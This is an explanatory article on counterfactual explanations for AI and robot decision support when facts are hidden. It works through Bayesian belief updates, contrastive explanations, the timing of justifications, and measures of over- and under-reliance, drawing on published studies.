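# Counterfactual explanations in AI decision support when the user cannot see the whole situation: compliance and decision quality

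## What is a counterfactual explanation when part of the situation is hidden?

A counterfactual explanation of a piece of advice states what would have had to be different for the system to recommend something else. In a common example, a bank's software rejects a loan application and explains that a higher salary would have led to approval. The applicant knows her own salary, so she can check the statement and perhaps act on it. But decision-support systems, which recommend an action and leave the choice to a person, often work under partial observability, meaning that some facts relevant to the decision are hidden from the person, the system or both.

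A scout robot goes ahead of a person through an unfamiliar town. It scans each building for danger, then recommends that the person enter with or without protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, but entering a dangerous building without it can be fatal. The scenario comes from a simulation that Wang, Pynadath and Hill built for experiments on trust, described in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016). The numbers below are invented, and simpler than theirs.

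### What the robot has to go on

The state is the set of facts about the world that matter to the task. Some are visible, such as where the robot and the person are standing, but any danger inside the building is hidden. Instead, the robot gets an observation, here a sensor reading of either "alarm" or "clear". Suppose 30% of the buildings in town are dangerous, and the sensor gives an alarm in 90% of the dangerous ones and a false alarm in 10% of the safe ones.

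Suppose the alarm goes off. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of danger:

P(danger | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

After a clear reading, the same rule gives a probability of danger of 0.03 / 0.66, or about 5%. Out of a hundred buildings, 30 are dangerous, and the sensor detects 27 of them. The other 70 are safe, but the sensor gives a false alarm in 7. So the alarm sounds at 34 buildings, 7 of which are safe.

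The probabilities that come out of this sum, 79% danger and 21% no danger, are the robot's belief. The word is a technical one and implies no inner life: a belief is a probability for each possible state, given everything observed so far. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, a standard reference, explain why a system needs the whole set of probabilities and not just the likeliest state. A robot that is lost may need to stop and look for a landmark, which a robot sure of its position need not do. Their general formula for the update is

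b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where b is the old belief, a the action just taken and o the observation that followed. The sum carries the old belief forward through T, the probabilities that the action changes the state. O then reweights each state by how likely it was to produce that observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A building does not change while the robot scans it, so the first step drops out and leaves the sum above.

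If the system has computed its belief correctly, that belief already includes all the information the readings give about the present state. If the robot scans twice, with independent errors, and gets one alarm and one clear in either order, the probability of danger returns to exactly 30%. Two alarms raise it to 97%.

A policy is a rule that turns beliefs into actions. A simple policy for the scout robot is to recommend gear whenever the probability of danger passes a decision threshold, the point at which the better action changes. In this example, the threshold lies somewhere between 5% and 79%. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, observations, observation probabilities and rewards. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The rewards encode the goals. Wang and colleagues'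 robot, for instance, can earn reward for exploring every building and for its teammate's health, and lose it as time passes.

These definitions have hardly changed. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with large language models, gives nearly the same ones and notes that exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Working systems therefore use approximations, and an explanation of their advice describes an approximate policy.

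### Why this rather than that?

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, reports that why-questions nearly always mean "Why P rather than Q?", though Q is often left unspoken. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, following the philosopher Peter Lipton. People mostly ask why when something has surprised them, and the foil is then whatever they had expected. Someone at the door of a building who asks "Why the gear?" probably means "Why the gear, when the last three buildings were fine without it?"

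An answer can explain a recommendation relative to one foil but not another. "There may be chemicals inside" explains why the robot recommended gear rather than no gear, but it does little to explain why it recommended gear rather than a second scan, because possible chemicals are a reason for both. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller quotes Lipton's condition that a good answer must cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. The alarm is the obvious candidate in the scout robot's case.

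Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for both a changed cause (the alarm had not sounded) and a changed outcome (the robot had recommended going in without gear). *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023), a study of drones that guide a person through a search, uses it for comparisons between a newly recommended route and the old one. People can use a counterfactual about causes to learn what the advice depends on, and a comparison of actions to learn how much they would gain by following it. They can learn either without learning the other.

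### Five things that could have been different

In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) start from a definition that suits the loan example, in which a counterfactual explanation describes how the input could change so that the model produces a different decision. They argue that this is too narrow for agents that act over time, whose choices also depend on goals, the weight given to competing objectives, outside events and social rules. When facts are hidden, the definition must also specify which "input" it means: the true state of the building, the reading taken from it, or the belief computed from the reading. These differ exactly when the sensor errs.

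| What differs | The scout robot's explanation after an alarm | Does it hold if the alarm was false? |
|---|---|---|
| True state | "Had there been no danger, I would have said safe." | No |
| Observation | "Had my sensor read clear, I would have said safe." | Yes |
| Belief | "Had the probability of danger been below my threshold, I would have said safe." | Yes |
| Goals | "Had speed mattered far more and your health far less, I would have said safe." | Yes |
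| Expected outcome | "Without gear you save a minute, but there is a 79% chance of danger inside." | Yes, as a statement of the odds |

The robot's belief about danger depends on how common danger is, as well as on what its sensor detects. If the robot moves to a town where only 2% of buildings are dangerous, the same alarm from the same sensor gives a probability of danger of about 16%, so the advice might well reverse. An explanation that mentions only the alarm leaves out how common danger is and how far the robot's model of its own sensor can be trusted. Wang and colleagues point out that a robot that overrates its sensors will have worse beliefs even if the sensors are unchanged.

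Counterfactuals about goals are the ones to reach for when two parties agree on the facts and still disagree. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine a self-driving car that fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front, where the useful explanation is that it would have braked had it preferred safety to speed. (They also list "expectations" among the causes of behaviour, by which they mean laws and social conventions, not expected outcomes.)

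Expected outcomes need more care, because they are averages over the belief and can look wrong once the hidden part of the situation is known. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, give an example. A simulated rescue robot searches a grid for a hidden target worth 500 points, and can earn 3 more by visiting a marked cell. Once the robot has found the target, the user can see where it was and asks why the robot did not go straight to the marked cell and then to the target. In that run, the user's path would have scored higher, 334 against 270 with later rewards discounted. But averaged over all the places where the target might have been, the robot's policy has an expected discounted frequency of finding it of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for the user's path. The robot's policy was therefore the better choice given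 what anyone knew at the start.

### The trouble with "had there been no danger"

The policy takes a belief as its input and has no access to the true state. The explanation about the true state is still the most natural one in the table to give, because it is short and concerns what the person cares about.

Of the 34 buildings where the alarm sounds, 7 have no danger and the robot recommends gear anyway, so "had there been no danger, I would have said safe" is false. In the other 27, removing the danger would still leave a 10% chance of a false alarm, so the sentence is true in about 24 of them, or roughly 70% of the 34. The exact share depends on what the sensor would have reported in those 27 buildings had there been no danger. They were never scanned in that condition, so data alone cannot settle this, and someone has to assume a causal model. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential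 Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) explicitly assumes one for the related question of how an outcome would have changed if a few actions in a sequence had been different.

A test that Miller's survey takes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl identifies the error. For one event to be the actual cause of another, both must have happened, and the second would not have occurred without the first. In a false alarm there was no danger, so danger cannot have caused the warning; the alarm did. A semifactual fits this case because it states what could have changed without changing the result: "Even if the building had been safe, this reading would have led me to recommend gear." Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, cites psychological work in which such "even if" statements weakened people's sense that the first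 event had caused the second, which is the right effect for a false alarm.

The statement about danger may explain very little even when it is true. Gajcin discusses a self-driving car that crashes, and the explanation that a lower speed would have prevented the crash. This is correct about driving, but it does not show whether the car misjudged the distance to the next vehicle or overestimated that vehicle's speed. Someone deciding whether to take the car's advice in future needs to know which error it made.

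Counterfactuals about the true state can still be useful. If the sensor were right 99% of the time in both kinds of building, only about 2% of alarms would be false, and the counterfactual would seldom mislead. Such counterfactuals mislead more often as more of the situation is hidden.

### The person at the door

A loan applicant who is told that a higher salary would have secured the loan can check her payslip, but the person outside the building has no way to check the chemical level. In the kind of team that Luebbers and colleagues study, people use machines for advice because the machines can typically access features that people cannot directly perceive. The explanation then rests on the same hidden evidence as the advice, so the person must trust both or neither.

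Some explanations give such a listener more information. Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for each part of the POMDP so that their robot could report an observation ("My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals"), a degree of confidence, the chance of injury, or the weakness of a sensor ("My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time"). The last type is unusual because it gives the listener a reason to discount the advice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only four works, including this line of research, that explain an action by both the features that led to it and its expected outcomes.

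Many explanations instead aim to get the person to go along with the advice. Luebbers and colleagues define a justification as an explanation given when the advice departs from what the person expects, and meant to convince or influence them. Miller uses the word for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. He also notes that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. A person who cannot see the whole situation will be persuaded by bad justifications they would otherwise catch, as well as by good ones, and this does harm when the advice is wrong.

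### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means choosing the action that the system recommended, whether or not the recommendation was right. Over-reliance means following advice that the person should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that the person should have followed. Wang and colleagues use the older names misuse and disuse for these failures. It can be unclear whether a person should have followed the advice. Someone who puts on gear after a false alarm has followed advice that was wrong about the building but sensible on the evidence, and researchers measuring good reliance have to decide how to count that.

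Engineers who study alarms use "compliance" and "reliance" differently. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer defined compliance as acting when the alarm sounds and reliance as not acting while it is silent. By these definitions, putting on gear after an alarm is compliance, and walking in unprotected after a clear reading is reliance. In the broader sense, both are compliance because both follow the recommendation.

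The older distinction between compliance and reliance still matters, because false alarms can reduce both. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. When the alarm often gave false alerts, students heeded it less. They also steered worse while it was silent, apparently because they had gone back to checking the gauge. An alarm that missed failures appeared to reduce only students' reliance on its silence. The groups were small, and the false-alarm rate was extreme, at 32 in 40 trials without a failure.

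In 2012, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested milder conditions in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*. Sixty students looked for a target digit in blurred images after a red or green cue. When red cues were right 75% of the time, slightly below the scout robot's 79%, the students showed no reliance on the green cues, even though those were right 90% of the time. Students in every group would have detected targets better by obeying the cues.

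## How does a system compute the explanation and decide when to give it?

Before the scout robot can state what would have changed its advice, someone has to fix the threshold at which the advice changes, and that depends on what the gear and an injury cost. Suppose the gear takes 40 seconds to put on and always works, and an unprotected person who meets danger loses 180 seconds to an injury. If p is the probability of danger, going in without gear costs 180p seconds on average, while wearing it costs 40 seconds whatever is inside. The gear is worthwhile when

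180p > 40, or p > 40/180 ≈ 22%

After an alarm, p is 79%, so the expected loss from going in without protective gear is 143 seconds. After a clear reading, p is about 5% and the expected loss is only 8 seconds, so the robot recommends going in without the gear.

The system takes the belief counterfactual directly from the threshold: "Had the probability of danger been below 22%, I would have said safe." For the observation counterfactual, it replaces the sensor reading with a different one, applies Bayes' theorem again, and checks whether the new probability falls on the other side of the threshold. A clear reading gives a 5% probability of danger, so "Had my sensor read clear, I would have said safe" is true.

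It's easy to get the counterfactual wrong without calculating the probabilities. If the robot had not scanned the building, the probability of danger would have been 30%, still above the 22% threshold, and the robot would have recommended gear anyway. The alarm therefore explains the advice when compared with a clear reading, but not when compared with no reading. After two alarms, changing one to clear brings the probability back to 30%, so the robot would still recommend gear, and the true counterfactual is "Had both scans read clear". The system can run the same check on how common danger is. With one alarm, the advice reverses if fewer than about 3% of the buildings in town are dangerous.

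This calculation counts an injury only as a 180-second delay. Including pain, lasting damage or the risk of death would make an injury count for more and lower the threshold. If the designers count an injury as more than 880 seconds, the robot recommends gear even after a clear reading. At an hour, for example, the threshold is 1.1%. The scan then has no effect on the advice, and "Had my sensor read clear, I would have said safe" is false. The weight the designers give an injury therefore determines which counterfactuals are true, and someone who values her safety differently may reasonably disagree with the robot while accepting its probabilities.

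Participants in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) faced almost exactly this choice. They searched simulated buildings for gunmen while a robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search took about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light, and anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost 20 seconds recovering. Heavy armour adds 4 seconds to avoid a possible loss of 20, so the threshold for wearing it is a 20% chance of gunmen.

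### When there is more than one probability

A single door needs only one probability. A robot finding its way through an unfamiliar building needs an estimate for every unexplored opening, and a change to any of them might alter its route. Stein, in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (2021), shows how to find belief counterfactuals in that case. His robot describes each opening by three numbers: the probability P that it leads to the goal, the expected cost R if it does, and the expected cost E of exploring it and finding a dead end. The expected cost of trying an opening is then

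Q = D + P·R + (1 − P)·(E + cost of the best remaining option)

where D is the distance to the opening.

In Stein's blog post about the paper, a robot must choose between entering a classroom and following a hallway. Suppose it stands at the classroom door, and the hallway certainly leads to the goal and takes 150 metres. The route through the classroom takes 100 metres if it leads to the goal. If it doesn't, the robot walks 40 extra metres before taking the hallway, for a total of 190. If P is the probability that the classroom leads to the goal, the average distance for a robot that enters it is 190 − 90P metres, which is less than 150 when P exceeds 44%. A robot that estimates P at 60% goes in, and explains that it would have followed the hallway if it had thought P was below 44%. That is enough for most people to identify the robot's mistake, because classrooms are usually dead ends.

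With many openings, nobody can solve for the threshold by hand. Stein's robot uses a neural network to make its estimates from a panoramic image. To answer "Why this way and not that way?", the method adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each reducing the chosen route's advantage over the route the person asked about, until the advantage disappears. The explanation is the difference between the old estimates and the new ones.

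Without a limit, this procedure would change every estimate slightly and produce an explanation too long to use. Stein therefore ranks the estimates by their influence on the choice and lets only the top few change, four in his first example. This guarantees that the changes the person hears about are enough to reverse the decision, though they aren't the only changes that would. In the classroom example, a much shorter hallway would also have reversed it.

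Stein tested the explanations by using them to train and correct the robot. Robots trained this way travelled a 9.1% shorter distance on average than a baseline without learning, and 12.7% shorter after corrections. This is good evidence that the explanations describe what drives the robot's choices, but it is not evidence of whether a person would follow the robot's advice.

Other methods search for changes to the observations. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) looks for laser readings that would make a small wheeled robot act differently. When the path was clear, the researchers searched for readings that would make the robot reverse. All four counterfactuals shown in the paper put an obstacle directly in front of the robot, so the researchers placed a cardboard box there to check. According to another counterfactual,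 more obstacles in front would make the robot drive forward. Such a counterfactual can correctly describe a learned policy and still make no sense to the person who hears it, in which case the policy itself may be flawed.

A counterfactual can also change where the system looked. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) gives a formal account that covers both sensing and physical actions, which would allow an answer such as "Had I scanned the back door first, I would have sent you that way." *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) builds a causal model from a behaviour tree, a common way of programming robots as a branching set of checks and actions. The method can produce counterfactuals in real time, including ones that trace a decision to earlier events, but the paper leaves user studies to future work. Such systems are still unusual. *Explaining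 Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for agents that learn by trial and error as limited, and applied mostly in grid worlds and Atari games.

### Comparing the advice with the user's own plan

A person who disagrees with a robot's route often has another in mind and wants to know what is wrong with that alternative. Kraske and colleagues let the user draw the alternative on a screen. The system converts the drawing into a fixed list of moves and compares those moves with the robot's policy over all the places where the hidden target might be.

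It could simply report two expected scores, but these would show only that one plan is better and not why. Kraske and colleagues instead break the score into features, meaning the separate things that earn reward or end the search. In their example, these are reaching a marked cell, finding the target, and running down the battery to what the robot needs to get home. For each state s and action a, the function φ(s, a) gives a 1 for every feature that is present and a 0 for every one that is not. The feature expectation of a policy π is

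μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(bₜ, aₜ) | π, b₀ ]

Here b₀ is the belief at the start, φ(bₜ, aₜ) is the average of φ over the belief at time t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one that makes later events count for less. The expected score is the sum of each feature expectation multiplied by the points that feature earns. This separates how often a plan achieves something from how much that thing is worth, and people can disagree about either.

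The first case study is the search from the previous section, in which the user asks why the robot did not go through the marked cell.

| | Robot's policy | User's path |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the marked cell (3 points) | 0.036 | 0.684 |
| Finding the target (500 points) | 0.731 | 0.296 |
| Expected score | 366 | 150 |
| Score in the run that took place | 270 | 334 |

The scores fit a discount of 5% per move. The user's path would have reached the target in eight moves and the robot took twelve, so the user is right about that run. But the path crosses only 9 of the 25 cells where the target might have been.

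Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the user that the optimal policy finds the target "about twice as often". That wording is slightly inaccurate, because a discounted frequency depends on both how often and how quickly a plan succeeds. Without the discount, the user's path finds the target in 9 cases out of 25, or 36%. The optimal policy has a battery figure of zero, and a search ends only when the robot finds the target or runs low on power, so the policy must find the target practically every time. It would be more accurate to tell the user that the optimal policy nearly always finds the target, while their own path finds it in 9 of 25 places. The user could check the figure for their own path by counting cells on the map.

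The same numbers yield a counterfactual about goals. The user's path would have beaten the robot's policy if the marked cell had been worth more than about 336 points instead of 3. A user who does care that much about the cell has found a real disagreement, and can change the weight. (The robot would then compute a new policy, which might do better than either.)

In the second case study, the user asks why the robot never visited the most valuable marked cell. The cell is eight moves from the start, and the battery lasts twelve moves, which is too few for a return trip. The system cuts the user's path short where the battery would force the robot to stop, then compares the shortened path with the robot's policy. Neither reaches the cell, but the robot's policy has a feature expectation of 0.550 for finding the target, against 0.241 for the shortened path. The battery limit is the useful part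 of the explanation, since the user's suggestion might have been a good one without it.

The method's weakness is that it treats the user's plan as a fixed list of moves that no new information can alter. The robot's sensor gives a noisy signal when the target is in a neighbouring cell. The robot's policy responds to such signals, but the user's path, as the system models it, does not. A sensible person who picked up a signal on the way to the marked cell would turn aside, so the comparison makes her plan look worse than it is and exaggerates the advantage of the advice. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. A fairer comparison would estimate how well the person could do by starting along her own route and acting sensibly from then on, which is closer to how Stein's formula treats an alternative.

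Tsirtsis (2025), in *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, computes similar-looking counterfactuals for a different purpose, which is to help decision-makers learn from past decisions. Given a completed series of decisions, his methods search for a slightly different series that would have produced a better outcome in the same episode. They assume that the decision-maker could observe the state throughout. If an important fact had been hidden, such a search could recommend a lucky guess, like the user's path in the first case study.

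### Value of information

Drawing a path takes effort, and the person has to realise that she wants an explanation. Luebbers and colleagues wanted their drones to offer justifications unprompted, but only when they were worth the interruption. They used the idea of value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Decision-makers usually use it to judge whether more information is worth getting before they act. Luebbers and colleagues reversed this, so that the drones weigh the value of giving information against the disruption to the person of stopping to read it.

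Their formula starts from two kinds of surprise. The first, D, is the difference between the reward the system expects the person to get by following the new recommendation and the reward the person expects from her own plan:

D = | expected reward of the new recommendation − expected reward of the person's plan |

The second, T, measures how far the two routes differ. It adds up the squares that lie on one route but not both, and gives less weight to squares further away, because people care more about what they are to do next:

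T = Σ ρ^d(s)

where d(s) is the distance from the person to square s, and ρ is a number between zero and one. The value of a justification is the largest of three weighted terms, and the system speaks if that value exceeds the cost C:

V = max(aD, bT, cD + kT), and justify if V − C > 0

(The paper uses gamma for both ρ and c, which are separate quantities.) The designers tune the weights and the cost for each task. The first term can be the largest only if c < a, and the second only if k < b, so all three terms matter only when both conditions hold.

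In an invented example of the rule, the drones' last recommendation to a player was to walk three squares east, for an expected 1.2 treasures. Let ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 0.4, c = 1, k = 0.3 and the cost be 0.75.

| New recommendation | D | T | aD | bT | cD + kT | Justify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three squares north, 1.5 treasures | 0.3 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Two squares east, then one north, 1.5 treasures | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.40 | No |
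| Same route as before, 0.7 treasures | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

In the first row, the two surprises exceed the cost only when combined. In the second, the routes diverge only at the last square, so the drones stay silent. In the third, the drones interrupt even though the advice has not changed, because the player's expected reward has fallen and D counts any change in it.

The rule measures how surprised the person is likely to be, while value of information in the older sense measures how much better she would decide. She might be equally surprised in two situations even if a justification would help her much more in one of them. For example, at the scout robot's door, after an alarm, wearing gear saves 103 seconds on average. If a justification raised the chance that she wears it by 20 percentage points, it would save about 21 seconds on average, more than the time taken by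 a five-second message. After one alarm and one clear reading, gear saves only 14 seconds on average, so the same message would save less than 3 seconds, which is less time than it takes.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) takes this second view. It treats an explanation as an extra signal in a decision problem and judges it by whether it improves the decision. It also allows for a person who can see features that the model lacks. The approach is difficult because a designer has to predict what people will do with the explanation.

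Zhou, Besch and colleagues, in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), used simulation to estimate what an explanation will lead someone to do, which the surprise formula leaves out. They collected 1,200 written directions to a hidden treasure on 24 maps. A language model turned each set of directions into rough instructions for a simulated walker that could see only its surroundings. Directions scored well if the walker arrived reliably, by a short path, without needing a new interpretation. In a later experiment with 150 people, higher-scoring directions led to shorter paths, by about 3.7 steps for each move up from bad to medium to good. However, the method was tested on directions rather than justifications for advice, and the people who wrote them knew where the treasure was.

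### Guessing what the person expects

Both D and T depend on the person's plan, which the drones cannot observe. Luebbers and colleagues assume she expects whatever the system last recommended, since the drones are her only source of information about where the treasure is. The system therefore compares its new recommendation with its previous one.

This is reasonable for a user who has been following along, but not for one who ignored the last recommendation, misread it, or had her own plan from the start. If the advice stays the same and she disagrees with it throughout, D and T remain at zero and she never gets a justification, although she is the person who most needs one. The system makes the opposite error when it explains a change whose reason she has already worked out. And if each recommendation resets the system's estimate of what she expects, ten small shifts can add up to a completely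 different route without any one of them being large enough to trigger an explanation.

A person's question is better evidence of what needs explaining. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) concerns agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. It argues that someone who asks "Why X and not F?" implies that X was the first action they did not expect, so everything before X needs no explanation.

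Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, give a kitchen robot a list of which actions people expect to follow which, so that it can explain surprising actions without being asked. If its next action is not expected to follow the last one, the robot explains it and adds the pair to the list. In their survey of 33 people about surprising robot behaviour, each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which would raise an even chance to about 77%. This supports using surprise as the trigger, but the survey measured preferences in imagined scenes. The list also records only actions, not the reasons for them, so once the robot has explained going to the dishwasher after the table, it will not explain it again, even if the reason is different next time.

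Two groups have tried to model the user in more depth. One of them, Akash and colleagues, treats the user's trust and workload as hidden states, each low or high, and estimates them from the user's compliance and response time. The robot then chooses how much information to show. They tested three versions against a system that did not adapt, and concluded that adjusting the display can optimise the team's performance. The aim is to match the user's trust to the robot's reliability, which gives a reason to adjust the display when trust is too high as well as when it is too low.

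In *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems* (2023), Natarajan, Xue and colleagues propose adding an estimate of the user's ability. Their robot would help people play the code-breaking game Mastermind, choosing when to advise, whether to explain, and what kind of explanation to give. Its reward would be the progress its help adds, minus the user's mental effort in considering that help. They had collected preliminary data from 36 people but had not yet trained the robot's policy.

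### Does better timing help?

Luebbers and colleagues tested their timing rule on ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction, whom they describe as experts. The students watched videos of three 21-turn treasure hunts. In one, the drones gave a justification every turn, in another every four turns, and in the third whenever the value-of-information rule triggered one. The videos paused when a justification could appear, and the students rated from 1 to 5 how useful one would be at that point.

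| Timing | Justifications per game | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Fixed interval | 5 | 2.74 |
| Value of information | 5 | 4.16 |

The informative comparison is between the last two rows, because they have the same number of justifications and differ only in timing. The rule evidently picks moments when onlookers think an explanation would be useful. But the students were rating videos and had no advice to follow or ignore. In the paper's larger experiment, people played the game themselves, but every group that received justifications received them under the value-of-information rule. That experiment therefore compared kinds of justification and could not show whether timing mattered.

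Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, varied the timing of explanations while people worked. Sixty participants watched a video feed from a robot searching a partly collapsed building in the game Minecraft, and marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. A trained researcher secretly played the robot. The robot sometimes left its planned route because of a blocked passage or a new opening. Depending on the group, it explained this without being asked, explained only on request, or never explained. A fourth group could also ask for explanations, and had practised asking the robot questions beforehand.

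The four groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they identified, the accuracy of their maps, their workload or their trust in the robot. The group that always got explanations made better maps than the group with practice in asking (p = 0.02), but this was one of several pairwise comparisons, made without correcting for their number after the overall test found no significant difference. Chiou and colleagues also fitted a regression in which a moderate number of explanations was associated with better performance. They counted only answers to "why" questions, so most of what the robot volunteered to the first group did not count as explanation. The people who asked a moderate number of questions may also have differed from the others in other ways. Wang, Calandra and Klös cite the experiment as evidence that well-timed explanations improve team performance, but the results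 do not support that claim.

Explanations may have made so little difference because participants could usually see the blocked passage on the video feed and already knew the reason for the detour. Explanations might help more when the user cannot see the robot's evidence. In the pilot sessions, most people in the on-request group never asked for anything, so the researchers added the group with practice. Practice led to more questions about where the robot was and what it was doing, but not more about why. A system that explains only when asked may therefore give few explanations.

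Later experiments also give mixed results. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but recovered better over time if it had. A researcher who measures only the next response may therefore miss the benefit of an explanation given at the moment of surprise.

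Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used a cooperative cooking game. Their first version announced the agent's current task at every time step, and pilot participants found this overwhelming. They then limited announcements to four situations, such as when the player was in the agent's way or the agent switched tasks, with at least six seconds between them. Among 38 players, those who got explanations scored 114 on average and those who did not scored 125, a difference that could easily be chance. Players with explanations appeared to improve faster from one session to the next, but this was not statistically significant either. The study was too small to detect any but large effects. The announcements also stated only what the agent was about to do, without any counterfactual.

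Some players did not notice the written messages until the last session. One who did reported that the agent kept announcing one task and then doing another. The agent chose its task again at every time step, so an accurate announcement could be out of date before the player acted on it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) lists when to explain as an open question for systems that carry out multi-step plans, where explaining beforehand could help people plan but might also overload them.

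## How can good compliance be told from bad?

Explanations are easy to compare by how often people comply, but higher compliance doesn't always mean better decisions. Suppose people follow a robot's advice at 70% of buildings when it gives no explanation and at 85% when it gives one. Whether the explanation helped them depends on how much of the extra advice they followed was right.

When there are only two options, every decision falls into one of four groups:

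| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Correct decision |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. Each rate has its own denominator, so a person can have a high over-reliance rate and still make few wrong decisions. If someone blindly follows a robot that is right 95% of the time, only 5% of her decisions are wrong, but her over-reliance rate is 100%.

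A researcher can fill in the whole table from three figures: the share of advice that was right (a), the share that people followed (c) and the share of decisions that were correct (d). Let x be the share of all decisions in which people followed right advice, and y the share in which they followed wrong advice. Then

c = x + y

d = x + (1 − a − y)

The bracket in the second line is the wrong advice that people rejected. With two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice has chosen correctly. Adding the two lines gives c + d = 2x + 1 − a, and subtracting them gives c − d = 2y + a − 1, so

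x = (c + d + a − 1) / 2

y = (c − d − a + 1) / 2

The over-reliance rate is y / (1 − a), and the under-reliance rate is 1 − x/a.

In this invented example, three groups of people each get a different explanation from a robot that is correct for 80 out of 100 buildings.

| Explanation | Compliance | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
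|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 75 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 6% |
| B | 80% | 68% | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 20% |
| C | 95% | 77% | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 5% |

Explanations A and B produce the same compliance, but people given A can mostly tell when the robot is wrong, while people given B follow 80% of both its right and its wrong advice. People given C can't tell either, but they decide better than people given B because they follow more of the advice and the robot is usually right. A researcher who looked only at correct decisions might therefore conclude that C had improved people's judgement, when it had only increased their compliance.

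*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely decision accuracy can vary at a given compliance rate. Its results imply that if advice is right at rate a and people follow it at rate c, their decision accuracy d can lie anywhere between |a + c − 1| and 1 − |a − c|. If the advice is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of it, they might decide correctly in anything from 40% to 100% of cases. People who cannot tell right advice from wrong would average 58%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) had made the same point with both rates at two-thirds, which gives a range of 33% to 100%. Low compliance is more informative, because if advice is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of it must do worse than the advice alone.

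Schoeffer and colleagues also applied their equations to published data, including a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model was right about 67% of the time. People who saw a fixed explanation followed 86% of its advice and were correct 61.5% of the time. The equations imply that they followed about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice, so their high compliance showed no ability to spot errors.

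The formulas fail when there are more than two options, because someone can reject wrong advice and then make a different mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people labelling images with a thousand possible labels. The system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. One person still ends up 82% accurate and the other 55%, because the first is much better at labelling images unaided.

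People can also follow advice in part, which a yes-or-no measure of compliance would not capture. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose a treatment from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). With one form of advice, people tended to respond to poor suggestions by choosing a square next to the suggested one, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions.

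### Right on the evidence, wrong in hindsight

All of this assumes that someone knows whether the advice was right. When the state is hidden, "right" has at least two meanings.

In every hundred buildings, the scout robot from the first section gives seven false alarms and misses three dangers, so its advice is right 90% of the time when judged by what was inside. The robot always recommends the better choice given its reading, so its advice is right every time when judged by the evidence it had. A person who always follows the robot has an over-reliance rate of 100% by the first standard, because she follows all ten wrong recommendations, but she makes no mistakes by the second.

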